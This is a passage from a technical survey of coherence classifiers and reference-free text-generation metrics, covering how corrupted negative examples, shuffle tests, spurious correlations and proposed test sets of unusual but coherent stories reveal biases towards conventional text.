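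Newer models use cues that BERT missed. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same when HellaSwag's question text was removed or replaced with meaningless filler. Length was one cue, since a small Llama model was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't. Adversarial filtering therefore removes the traces that the filtering classifier can find, and a stronger classifier may find others.

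### Shuffled articles

Shuffling an article changes the order of its sentences but not their wording. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained encoder similar to BERT, to separate Wall Street Journal articles from shuffled copies. The model reached a record 97.8% accuracy after less than ten minutes of training on one graphics processor. Laban and colleagues argue that it had probably learned features specific to shuffled text, which needn't make it a good judge of coherence.

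They don't identify those features, but one simple feature might be enough. Suppose a classifier only checks whether a text's first sentence is a typical opening. Shuffling an article of 20 sentences moves a different sentence to the front 95% of the time. If the classifier recognises openings perfectly, it is right about every original and 95% of the shuffled copies, so its accuracy is 97.5%. Its average loss is 0.10, compared with 0.69 for guessing, which leaves little for a more demanding feature to improve. It would give a score of 0.95 to any text with a normal opening, including the contradictory story about Anna's puppy, and a very low score to a coherent story that starts in the middle of a conversation.

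Laban and colleagues propose using the shuffle test only on models not trained on shuffled text. A language model can be tested this way by computing the probability of each version and labeling the less probable one as shuffled. With this method, the medium-sized GPT-2 got 91.2% on the Wall Street Journal articles, close to the 93% of the best earlier model trained on the task.

This removes the shuffle-specific cues, but it makes the result depend on predictability, which is reasonable only because both versions contain the same sentences.

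They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences while keeping the order within each block. Larger blocks leave fewer places where a sentence doesn't follow from the one before it. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for people and for the medium-sized GPT-2.

| Sentences per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news articles | 97.5 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
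| GPT-2, news articles | 95.3 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-2, legal texts | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2, Reddit posts | 89.5 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-2, average of the three | 94.5 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.9 |

People stayed accurate while the model got worse, which suggests that the model depends heavily on the number of bad transitions. People were tested only on news articles, so the fair comparison is on those, where the model lost 10 points and people lost 3.5. The model's average drop across all the texts was larger, but much of it came from the Reddit posts. The human readers also included the paper's authors, who may have been better at the task than ordinary readers.

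Block shuffling makes the opening sentence a weaker cue, but still a useful one. With four blocks of five sentences, the first block stays in place about a quarter of the time, so a classifier that only recognised openings would be right about 88% of the time.

### UNION's four kinds of damage

To make the corrupted stories for UNION, Guan and Huang used a program that randomly chose the kinds of damage for each story, with weights of 40% for reordering, 30% for substitution, 20% for negation and 10% for repetition. They did not test for the cues in the third column of the table, but their procedure makes those cues available to the classifier.

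| Damage | Procedure | Easy cue | Coherent text with the same cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat one to four words, or repeat a sentence and delete the next one | Doubled words or sentences | A folk tale with a refrain |
| Substitution | Replace 15% of keywords with opposites or random words, or insert a sentence from another story | Words that rarely occur together | A story that combines unusual subjects |
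| Reordering | Put sentences in a random order | An untypical first or last sentence | A story that opens in the middle of the action |
| Negation | Add or remove words such as "not" by rule | Too many negations, or negations in odd places | A story about something that didn't happen |

Some of the damage also breaks the grammar. *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation* (Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows what UNION's procedure does to a story about Jenny, who goes fishing and catches nothing. Her chair becomes "a relaxer", "packed it up" becomes "unpack it up", and a sentence about Jim's workout program appears in the middle. A classifier could reject this story just because of its bad English. Guan and Huang did remove one cue by replacing all names in ROCStories with placeholders for male, female and unknown, so a new name like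 Jim's would no longer reveal the inserted sentence.

UNION's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with people's ratings of 400 generated stories, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictability under GPT-2 reached 0.25, and a classifier trained with machine-written stories as negative examples reached only 0.04. Training on particular kinds of damage also helped UNION score stories with similar faults. When Guan and Huang left out repetition as a kind of damage, the correlation on a set with many repetitive stories fell from 0.69 to 0.47. A simple cue can thus be useful as long as generators make the mistake it detects.

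It is less clear how UNION treats coherent stories of different kinds, because only 19 of the 400 stories counted as reasonable. An evaluator that detects crude damage may also still miss subtler faults. Liu and colleagues tested UniEval, another learned evaluator, on their damaged passages. On the scale they used for perplexity, its coherence score moved by 41.1 when they shuffled words and by 21.1 when they mixed in sentences from other documents. It moved by only 1.8 for contradictions and −0.2 for reversed causes, compared with 1.1 for a harmless paraphrase. They had to adapt UniEval to passages without a source text, so these figures may understate its usual performance.

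### Damaging the plot

Ghazarian and colleagues wanted corrupted stories in natural English, so they damaged the plots and had a language model write the stories. They represented each plot as a short list of key phrases and fine-tuned the model, BART, to turn such lists into stories. A program then applied two to four kinds of damage to the plots of other human stories: moving events out of their logical order, inserting contradictory ideas, repeating phrases, or replacing phrases with random ones. BART wrote a story from each damaged plot. In the new version of Jenny's story, she takes her worms and a chair and decides "to play with them", which is odd but grammatical. Finally, adversarial filtering selected the three hardest of six such stories for each human one.

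The table shows how well classifiers trained on different corrupted examples agreed with people's plausibility ratings, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. All the ROCStories classifiers started from the same pretrained encoder. A different encoder was used for WritingPrompts, a collection of much longer stories from an online forum.

| Corrupted examples | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
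|---|---|---|
| Random sentences inserted | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Keywords replaced | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UNION's procedure | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Damaged plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Damaged plots with filtering | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The choice of corrupted examples matters, but the plot method brings back the confound from SWAG, because people wrote all the positive examples and BART wrote all the negative ones. The test stories were also half human-written and half machine-written. A classifier that only recognised machine-written text would therefore give the human half higher scores, and people probably rated that half higher too. Ghazarian and colleagues themselves suggest that the high correlations for long stories may reflect how easily both people and metrics can identify the machine-written ones. Filtering should weaken this cue but, as HellaSwag showed, may not remove it.

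### Many hard negatives

Another approach keeps simple shuffling but chooses the shuffled copies more carefully. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, started from XLNet, another pretrained encoder, and trained it to compare each Wall Street Journal article with five shuffled copies at once. If f is the score, D⁺ the original, D₁⁻ to D₅⁻ the copies and τ a fixed margin, the loss is

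loss = −log [e^f(D⁺) / (e^f(D⁺) + Σⱼ e^(f(Dⱼ⁻) − τ))]

The loss is small when the original scores far above all five copies. To find harder copies, the researchers generated 50 for each article, scored them with the current model, and trained on the five with the highest scores. The cues that the model has already learned are less useful for telling these copies from the original.

Training on hard copies alone was unstable. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore added a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network whose weights φ′ slowly follow the weights φ of the main one:

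φ′ ← μφ′ + (1 − μ)φ

With μ = 0.9999999, each step moves the second, slower network one ten-millionth of the way towards the main network. The slow network also encodes the hard copies, and a queue stores the 1,000 most recent encodings. An additional loss term trains the main network to represent an original article much as the slow network does, and to keep that representation apart from those in the queue. The slow network receives only a random stretch of each original, which makes text length a less useful cue.

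The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better text. Guessing would give 50%. Experts rated the machine-written summaries, and the Wikipedia pairs differ in one inserted sentence.

| Model | Shuffled news | Summaries | Wikipedia | Story cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 94.1 | 46.3 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| XLNet, one shuffled copy | 98.2 | 64.8 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
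| XLNet, five shuffled copies | 98.6 | 66.9 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| XLNet, hard copies and momentum encoder | 98.6 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

The earlier model took a shortcut, recognising shuffled news almost perfectly but doing no better than guessing on two of the other tests. The new training method improved results outside the shuffle test by only one to three points. Most of the progress came from fine-tuning a strong pretrained encoder.

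Jwalapuram and colleagues also compared two kinds of damage in training on CNN articles. Training with inserted sentences gave 97.8% for finding inserted sentences in CNN articles and 57.9% on the summaries. Training with shuffled copies gave 92.6% and 66.6%. The real texts came from the same collection, so the difference shows how strongly the choice of damage affects what the score measures.

On hand-made tests, the full model detected every wrong pronoun. But it preferred the original text only 78% of the time when the change was an added "not", and 80% of the time when the change made a number impossible, such as an athlete's 6.7 wins.

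### Artificial errors in hallucination detection

Researchers who build detectors for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in generated text, face the same problem. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that in several popular test sets, the labels correlate with surface differences in the text. As a control, it measures how well a detector performs using only the text, without the internal model signals that the other detectors are supposed to use. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many such test sets, warns that good results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones.

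Detectors trained on artificial errors can sometimes recognise real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on scientific peer reviews into which one language model had inserted errors. The detectors did almost as well when other models inserted the errors, so they probably weren't relying on one model's style. The best detector also found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 authentic reviews. However, its false positive rate was 22.1%, which would mean about 250 false alarms if each real error was in a different review.

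### Unusual coherent texts are still missing

All of these methods make the negative examples harder but leave the positive examples unchanged. Jwalapuram and colleagues used more shuffled copies but kept the same Wall Street Journal articles as their coherent examples. UNION and the plot-guided classifiers still take their positive examples from ROCStories and WritingPrompts. Better corrupted examples can't add any kind of coherent text that those collections lack.

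Harder negatives can help unusual texts indirectly. If fewer of the corrupted examples resemble an unusual text, its density ratio rises. Conventional stories with a single contradiction would be better negatives in this respect than random mixtures of subjects. But if an unusual kind of story is missing from the real texts, its scores still depend on how the classifier extrapolates.

A classifier trained on subtle contradictions might extrapolate well, because checking for contradictions is useful in any story. It might also learn to treat anything unusual as a contradiction. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* gives some reason to expect this, though its evidence comes from only 25 pairs of stories. The language models in that study were more sensitive to events that clash with a typical setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to characters who act against a trait the story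 has given them. Human readers showed no such difference. A classifier with the same tendency could mark down a story because a lighthouse keeper pays his rent in moths, and then overlook a real contradiction later in the story. To correct this tendency, a builder would have to add coherent stories with unusual events to the positive class.

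## Why good validation results can miss the bias, and tests that expose it

People who build a coherence classifier usually validate it in two ways. They measure how accurately it distinguishes real texts from corrupted ones, using texts it did not see in training, and how well its scores correlate with human ratings of generated texts. A classifier that rewards resemblance to its training corpus can do well on both measures.

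High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the classifier has done more than memorise its training texts. But the held-out texts come from the same corpus, and the same program damages them, so a shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. For instance, a classifier that only recognises typical opening sentences would still do very well.

Human ratings are a better check because readers don't share the classifier's shortcuts, but the choice of texts weakens this check. Researchers usually collect ratings for stories from a few generators, all trained on the same corpus as the classifier. The weaker generators jumble subjects together, so their stories tend to be both unusual and incoherent. The stronger ones write conventional stories that mostly make sense. Because the stories that resemble the corpus also tend to be the coherent ones, a classifier that rewards resemblance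 can still agree with the human ratings.

Suppose readers judge 100 such stories, with these invented results:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content | 45 | 15 |
| Odd content | 5 | 35 |

A score that gives 1 to familiar stories and 0 to odd ones ignores coherence, yet it has a correlation of 0.61 with the readers' judgements. That is well above the 0.37 that UNION reached in its original validation. Adding 100 stories from a generator that writes only odd stories, 90 of them coherent, lowers the correlation to 0.07, because oddness no longer reliably indicates incoherence.

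### Accuracy on shuffled text and usefulness elsewhere

Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, tested whether success on artificial examples carries over to real uses. They trained five coherence models to tell Wall Street Journal articles from shuffled copies. Then they gave each model 20,680 pairs of news documents, one translated by a person and one by a machine, and counted how often the model scored the human translation higher. To confirm that the human translations were more coherent, they had three people rank 100 samples, and these people preferred the human translations, with an agreement of 0.84.

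The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%. The entity grid is a later version of Barzilay and Lapata's model.

| Model | Shuffled articles | Translations | Translations, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 48.7 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Neural entity grid with word meanings | 88.5 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| Transferable model | 91.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
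| Unified model | 93.2 | 43.4 | 77.4 |

The two models that did best on shuffled articles did worst on translations. Unfamiliar subject matter probably doesn't explain this, since all the texts were news. Mohiuddin and colleagues point out that machine translation systems mostly work sentence by sentence, so two translations of a document have their sentences in the same order. A model that has only learned to detect disturbed order therefore has little basis for choosing between them. The result shows that the models' skill was narrow, but not that they preferred text resembling their training corpus.

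The last column is harder to interpret. Retraining used human translations as positive examples and machine translations as negative ones, so the unified model may have learned to recognise machine translation, the same confound as in SWAG. But its agreement with people's rankings of the machine translations also rose, from 0.78 to 0.83. Recognising machine translation wouldn't obviously help with that, so the model may also have learned a little about coherence.

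The results on summaries were similar. On summaries that readers had rated for coherence, agreement with the readers was only 0.38 for the transferable model and 0.35 for the unified model, compared with 0.52 to 0.70 for the three entity-based models. Mohiuddin and colleagues concluded that the field needed a coherence test set independent of the training tasks.

Jwalapuram and colleagues, whose harder shuffled copies improved results on several such tests, also tried their model on text from language models. They had four language models continue the same story prompts and asked people which of two continuations was more coherent. Removing ties and pairs with low agreement left 1,046 pairs. On shuffled articles, the full model made less than a quarter as many errors as the older unified model. But its agreement with the readers on generated text was barely higher, at 0.473 compared with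 0.463, and people mainly want such a model for comparing generated text.

### Testing UNION on other corpora and generators

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested story metrics much more widely, including UNION, which two members of the team had created. The team trained the same five generators separately on ROCStories and WritingPrompts, generated 200 stories with each trained version, and collected five ratings of each story's overall quality.

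UNION's correlation with the ratings was 0.41 for the ROCStories generators and 0.33 for the WritingPrompts generators, the best of any metric in both cases. The table shows its results when the stories came from a different corpus than its training data.

| UNION's training corpus | Stories from ROCStories generators | Stories from WritingPrompts generators |
|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 0.41 | 0.23 |
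| WritingPrompts | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Each column contains the same stories and human ratings, so only the classifier's training corpus changes. For the ROCStories generators, this change halved the correlation. Such a drop would be expected if much of UNION's success came from learning what stories in a particular corpus look like. Another possible explanation is that a classifier trained on long stories is worse at finding faults in five-sentence stories. With the same switch, the correlation for perplexity under a fine-tuned GPT-2 fell only from 0.28 to 0.25 on the ROCStories generators, which left it slightly ahead of UNION.

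The correlations were also much lower within the output of a single generator, ranging from 0.10 to 0.32 for ROCStories and from 0.02 to 0.15 for WritingPrompts. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because one generator's stories vary less in quality than those of five generators together. Still, it suggests that much of the 0.41 correlation came from telling weak generators from strong ones. All the generators had learned from the same corpus, and the weak ones presumably imitated it less well, so resemblance to the corpus could produce much of that result.

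The ratings provide very little evidence about how a metric scores coherent but unusual stories. Only 46 of the 1,000 stories from ROCStories generators and 35 of the 1,000 from WritingPrompts generators had an average rating above 4 out of 5. A metric could score every good but unusual story among them incorrectly without much effect on the overall correlation.

Guan and colleagues also made controlled changes to human-written stories. Some changes damaged coherence, and a good metric's scores should correlate strongly with the label that separates intact stories from damaged ones. Other changes were meant to be harmless, and for these the correlation should be close to zero. The table gives UNION's results on ROCStories, where stories have about 50 words, and on WritingPrompts stories cut to about 250 words.

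| Change to the story | Should be | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sentences | High | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Added negations or opposites | High | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Cause and effect reversed | High | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Events in the wrong order | High | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Typing errors | Near 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Synonyms | Near 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Sentence paraphrased | Near 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

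On ROCStories, UNION responded more consistently to typing errors in under 2% of the words than to any kind of incoherence in these tests. On both collections, it responded more consistently to synonym substitutions than to reversals of cause and effect. The rows are only roughly comparable because a correlation depends on how many stories carry each label, which varies. Synonyms chosen from a dictionary can also be clumsy, so that change is not always harmless. But a misspelled word doesn't stop a story from making sense, and neither of these problems explains a correlation of 0.60. Guan and colleagues suggest that misspellings produce words missing from the model's vocabulary.

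On the longer stories, UNION almost lost its ability to detect reversed causes and misplaced events, but it got better at detecting added negations and opposites.

### When a metric follows the wrong property

The invented familiarity score is an extreme case of what Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, define formally. Let H be the human judgement of a text, F the metric's score, and S some simpler attribute such as length. S is a spurious correlate if it is correlated with H in the texts used for validation but not in a carefully constructed test set. The metric F is spuriously correlated with S if two conditions hold:

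1. F is highly correlated with H in the validation texts but not in the constructed test set.
2. F is still correlated with S in the constructed test set.

In their illustration, a validation set contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense, so a grammar checker would look like an excellent judge of quality. In the invented story example, S is familiarity, the first 100 stories are the validation set, and all 200 approximate the constructed test set.

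Durmus and colleagues tested several dialogue metrics for this problem. The closest to a coherence classifier is MAUDE, which learned to tell real replies in a conversation from artificially damaged ones. On PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters, its scores correlated more strongly with perplexity under GPT-2 (0.373) than with human ratings (0.303). The researchers computed perplexity on the reply alone, so it can't measure whether the reply fits the conversation. On another collection, TopicalChat, the correlations were 0.243 with perplexity and 0.135 with human ratings. On a third, DailyDialog, both were slightly below zero.

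These correlations suggest a dependence on perplexity but don't prove it, because good replies might also tend to be predictable, and any good metric would then have some correlation with perplexity. The formal definition requires a test set in which reply quality and perplexity are not correlated, and Durmus and colleagues did not build one for dialogue.

One study tested two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, on the faithfulness of summaries. A faithful summary states only what its source article supports, so the result bears on coherence by analogy. Summaries that copy long passages from the article are usually faithful. The study measured copying by density, the average length of the copied segments, and found that both metrics correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings, and DAE had correlations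 of 0.76 and 0.38.

Durmus and colleagues tested how often each metric ranked pairs of summarisation systems, drawn from 16, in the same order as the human ratings. A smaller group contained the systems that copied little (density below 30) and were still very faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5). Within this group, density no longer indicates which system is better.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the faithful, low-copying group |
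|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Systems in the smaller group have similar ratings, so they would be harder to rank even with a good metric. That could explain a fall from 80% towards 50%, but not a fall to 38%, which is worse than chance and close to the result for density itself. The metric was misleading for people comparing the best current systems, who are the most likely to rely on such a metric.

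The last row is a remedy that Durmus and colleagues tried. They trained a faithfulness classifier on FactCC's artificial examples and attached a second predictor, which tried to work out the summary's density from the classifier's internal representation. The predictor was trained to succeed, while the encoder was trained to make it fail. In effect, the encoder minimised

loss = (faithfulness loss) − λ × (density loss)

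where λ rose gradually from 0 to 1. The same classifier without the second predictor was right on only 27.7% of the pairs in the smaller group, so the adversarial training made a large difference. Its correlation with density was 0.28. But 59.2% is still not much better than guessing.

A developer could try the same with a coherence classifier, using familiarity in place of density, but would first have to define and measure familiarity, which is harder than doing so for copying. The training data must also include texts that are familiar but inconsistent, or consistent but unfamiliar. If every real text is both familiar and consistent and every corrupted text is neither, an encoder that removes information about familiarity must also remove information about consistency, and the classifier can no longer distinguish real texts from corrupted ones.

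### Comparing damage with harmless rewriting

A metric can give damaged text a lower score simply because the text has changed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged texts in many ways and counted a metric as failing if the damaged set did not score worse than the original. They found some severe failures, including one with nonsense made by stringing together random picks from the ten most common four-word sequences in a collection of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's perplexity was 25.6 for real paragraphs and 4.5 for this nonsense, so a metric that rewards low perplexity would score the nonsense much higher. But their test doesn't compare the damage with harmless edits, so a metric that penalised every edit would pass.

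The tests that Liu and colleagues designed for CHORD in September 2026 add that comparison. They started with 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in nine ways:

- contradicting an earlier sentence
- reversing cause and effect
- inserting a sentence that doesn't follow from the text before it
- drifting to another topic
- reordering sentences
- shuffling words within sentences
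- repeating sentences
- mixing in sentences from diffusion language models, a type of generator that often produces disjointed text
- mixing in sentences from unrelated documents

As a control, a language model paraphrased sentences in the same passages while keeping their claims and order. The same model created the first four kinds of damage by rewriting one, two or three sentences per passage, and it paraphrased the same numbers of sentences. A metric therefore can't pass those tests just by measuring how much text has changed.

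The metrics use different scales, so Liu and colleagues standardised them. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of human text and measured how far apart the metric placed them. With μ₀ as the average of these distances and σ₀ as their standard deviation, a raw distance s becomes

z = (s − μ₀)/σ₀

A z of 5 means that the edited passages lie five standard deviations further from human text than one human sample usually lies from another. The quantity that decides the test is the difference between damage and paraphrase:

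Δz = z(damage) − z(paraphrase)

A metric counts as detecting a kind of damage only if the whole 95% confidence interval for Δz is above zero. The interval comes from resampling the 500 passages 200 times, using the same passages for damage and paraphrase each time.

The table shows z for the heaviest version of each of three kinds of damage and of the paraphrase. BARTScore and UniEval are both evaluators built on pretrained language models.

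| Metric | Contradiction | Cause reversed | Sentences reordered | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 1.1 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| MAUVE, GPT-2 features | 27.6 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| MAUVE, ELECTRA features | 2.6 | 3.0 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| UniEval, coherence | 1.8 | −0.2 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| BARTScore | −0.4 | −0.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 25.6 | 358 | 6.0 |

MAUVE's result of 27.6 for contradictions with GPT-2 features would look excellent without the last column. By the rule for Δz, neither UniEval nor BARTScore detected contradictions or reversed causes, though Liu and colleagues had to adapt both metrics to passages without a source text.

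CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage in their most severe form. It missed some milder versions, including passages with a single reversed cause. The language model that edited the passages came from the same family as CHORD's own model, so CHORD might have been detecting patterns typical of that family. When Liu and colleagues repeated the edits with another company's model, CHORD detected the damage in 11 of the 12 conditions that involved language-model edits, compared with 10 before.

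A contradiction changes what a passage says and a paraphrase doesn't, so a metric that reacted to any change of meaning, coherent or not, could still pass the test for contradictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no control can match this kind of damage in every respect. A stronger control would change the facts of a passage consistently, so that the meaning differs but everything still fits together.

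### Agreement with readers and its limits

Liu and colleagues also compared CHORD with 3,240 human judgements from an earlier study of MAUVE. The judgements covered eight generators, made up of four sizes of GPT-2, each with two ways of choosing the next word. Readers saw two continuations of a prompt and said which made more sense. CHORD's ranking of the generators had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the readers' ranking, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 27 of the 28 pairs of generators.

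This is an excellent result, but other metrics did nearly as well. Fréchet-BERT Distance, an older metric that compares the averages and spread of BERT's representations, reached 0.93, even though it had failed to distinguish contradictions from paraphrase, with a z of 0.2 for each. Perplexity, which had also failed, reached 0.88 when the researchers measured how far each generator's perplexity was from that of human text. A metric can therefore rank eight versions of the same generator much as readers do without being sensitive to contradictions. The larger versions probably write text that is more coherent and also more like human text in general, so a metric that tracks either property ranks them well.

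CHORD measures how far output is from a set of human texts, so output that matches those texts gets the best possible score. Any difference from them can worsen the score, even if it makes the output more coherent. If the reference texts are news articles, a generator of coherent stories about rent paid in moths could score poorly.

How much this matters depends on how much besides coherence remains in the representations, and a side experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a good deal does. They took 1,000 safe replies from a chatbot and replaced half of them with unsafe replies. As a control, they used safe replies to the same requests. With its usual coherence prompt, CHORD's z was 135 higher for the unsafe replies than for the control. The unsafe replies may have been somewhat less coherent, but the obvious difference is in their content. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign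 that the method could be useful for other purposes. It also suggests that unusual content can move the score, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure coherence alone.

A small comparison with readers suggests the same. CHORD's distance was 0.17 for fresh human text, 19.8 and 28.4 for the two GPT-2 models, and 51 to 58 for four diffusion and flow models, which don't write word by word. Two readers who compared human and machine passages preferred the human text in 89% of judgements against the diffusion and flow models. Against GPT-2, they preferred the human text in only 47.5% of judgements and GPT-2's in 32.5%, and the rest were ties. CHORD thus placed GPT-2 far from human text, although the readers showed no clear preference between them. However, only 20 pairs involved GPT-2, and the readers saw shorter passages than CHORD scored.

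### A test set of unusual but coherent texts

None of these tests includes coherent texts chosen because they are unlike the training corpus. In a partial precedent, OpenMEVA, Guan and colleagues tested whether metrics notice unrelated sentences. They selected coherent stories whose sentences share few related words, such as one in which Craig learns he has cancer and decides to fight it, but those stories still came from ROCStories and WritingPrompts.

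A better design would vary convention and coherence separately. The following invented story exists in four versions:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Tom paid his rent in cash. His landlady counted the notes. One was missing, so he still owed her ten dollars. | Tom paid his rent in cash. His landlady counted the notes. None was missing, so he still owed her ten dollars. |
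| Unusual | Tom paid his rent in moths. His landlady counted the wings. One pair was missing, so he still owed her a moth. | Tom paid his rent in moths. His landlady counted the wings. No pair was missing, so he still owed her a moth. |

Moving across a row introduces the same logical fault, and moving down a column changes the content but keeps the logic. All four versions have nearly the same length and sentence structure, so neither is useful as a cue. Changing cash to moths also provides the control that the CHORD tests lack, because it alters the meaning consistently.

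Rewritten stories like these should be only part of the set, since real unusual writing differs from ordinary stories in more than its nouns. The retold stories that Gangal and colleagues collected for *NAREOR* could supply unusual orders of events, and published fiction, folk tales and later generators could supply other kinds of unusual writing. Each of the four groups should contain human and machine writing in the same proportions, so that telling the two apart doesn't help the classifier.

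The simplest way to find texts unlike the corpus is to look for word sequences it doesn't contain, but selecting on this alone would bring in a lot of awkward writing, which a classifier could be right to mark down. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared this kind of novelty with 8,618 annotations by expert writers, who judged whether expressions were new, made sense and suited their context. Among the quarter of expressions that were most novel by this measure, about 91% did not count as creative. In text from open-source language models, more novel sequences also tended to suit their context less well.

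Distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts, has a related problem. *CuriousTogether* (2026) measures a story's novelty by its embedding distance from a reference story and notes that this can reward drifting off topic, so it adds separate coherence checks by people and LLM judges. *GENIE* (2026) looks more suitable. It measures novelty against a specified population of texts by asking questions about each response's content, and simple rewording has little effect on the result. A builder could use the training corpus as the population and ask, for instance, what the characters use as money.

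The coherence labels should come from readers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with human ratings of short stories and found a substantial disconnect. Using another metric to choose the coherent texts could therefore bring back the bias the set is meant to expose. Several readers should rate each story without knowing its source. They may find some unusual stories less coherent, as they did with the retold stories in *NAREOR*, so the fairest comparison uses pairs whose conventional and unusual versions received similar coherence ratings.

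With such pairs, the bias is easy to measure:

convention gap = (average score of conventional coherent texts) − (average score of unusual coherent texts)

An unbiased classifier would have a gap near zero. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 200 pairs give a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.06. The same set also shows how often an unusual coherent text scores above a conventional incoherent one.

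Both results are worth reporting because the classifier in the constructed example with models A and B would pass the comparison of single texts perfectly but have a convention gap of 0.94 − 0.33 = 0.61.

A small gap would be reassuring only for the kinds of unusual text in the set. A classifier that handles moths well might still penalise flashbacks or dialogue without names. The set is also tied to one corpus, because a story that is unusual beside ROCStories may be ordinary beside WritingPrompts. If the builder trains on the set to close the gap, a fair test of the result needs new texts, preferably of kinds not in the training texts.

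## How the bias shows up in published comparisons of story generators

Published comparisons of story generators rarely include coherent stories chosen for being unusual, so they can't show whether a classifier scores such stories lower than equally coherent conventional ones. Some allow a rougher check because they report the classifier's average scores for both human-written and generated stories. If the generated stories score higher, either they are more coherent or the classifier rewards something other than coherence.

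### A generator that outscored human stories

Machine-written stories did score higher in *Long Text Generation by Modeling Sentence-Level and Discourse-Level Coherence* (Guan, Mao and colleagues, 2021). Two of its authors had created UNION the year before. The paper introduces a story generator called HINT and compares it with other generators on ROCStories, using 88,344 stories for training and 4,909 for testing. Each generator received the first sentence of a test story and wrote the rest.

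Two classifiers based on RoBERTa were trained to measure coherence. The "relatedness" classifier learned to tell human stories from copies with randomly substituted words, phrases and sentences. The "order" classifier learned to tell human stories from shuffled copies. Both were trained on the same stories as the generators.

The table shows average scores for some of the generators and for the human stories. Distinct-4 measures diversity as the number of different four-word sequences in all the stories divided by the total number of four-word sequences.

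| Stories written by | Relatedness | Order | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.919 | 0.813 | 0.684 |
| BART | 0.916 | 0.816 | 0.699 |
| BART with HINT's extra training tasks | 0.968 | 0.837 | 0.710 |
| HINT | 0.987 | 0.882 | 0.693 |
| People | 0.970 | 0.903 | 0.891 |

HINT scored higher than the human stories on relatedness but not on order. The relatedness gap is only 0.017, but it is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test stories. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean m have a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), so with 4,909 stories on each side, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.003. A classifier from a different training run might still produce a different gap.

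### Three explanations for the lower human score

Guan and colleagues noticed the result and suggested three possible reasons for it.

One explanation is that the sentences of some human stories are related only implicitly, and the classifier can't do the reasoning needed to connect them. In a story the researchers used in another experiment, Lilly is afraid of heights, gets talked into riding a roller coaster, hates it, and throws up afterwards. The sentences share few related words, so a classifier that looks for such words might mistake some of the sentences for substituted ones. The researchers collected 563 such stories but don't report how the classifier scored them.

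Another possible reason is that some of the human stories really are poorly connected. This could explain the whole gap, because the human average is only 0.030 below a perfect score, as it would be if 3% of the human stories scored 0 and the rest were perfect.

They also suggest that generators tend to write a limited set of texts with generic plots, which may easily get high relatedness scores. This is the bias towards conventional text, and all the generators' low distinct-4 scores are consistent with it.

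Sampling settings can make generated stories more conventional than the corpus the generators were trained on. All the generators in the comparison used a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable words more probable, and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities total at least 90%. Suppose a generator has learned that one word follows in 85% of cases and another in 15%. If the temperature is applied first, as it is in common software, it changes these probabilities to about 92% and 8%. Nucleus sampling then removes the less common word because the other exceeds 90% alone. A turn of events that 15% of human writers would choose could disappear from the output this way.

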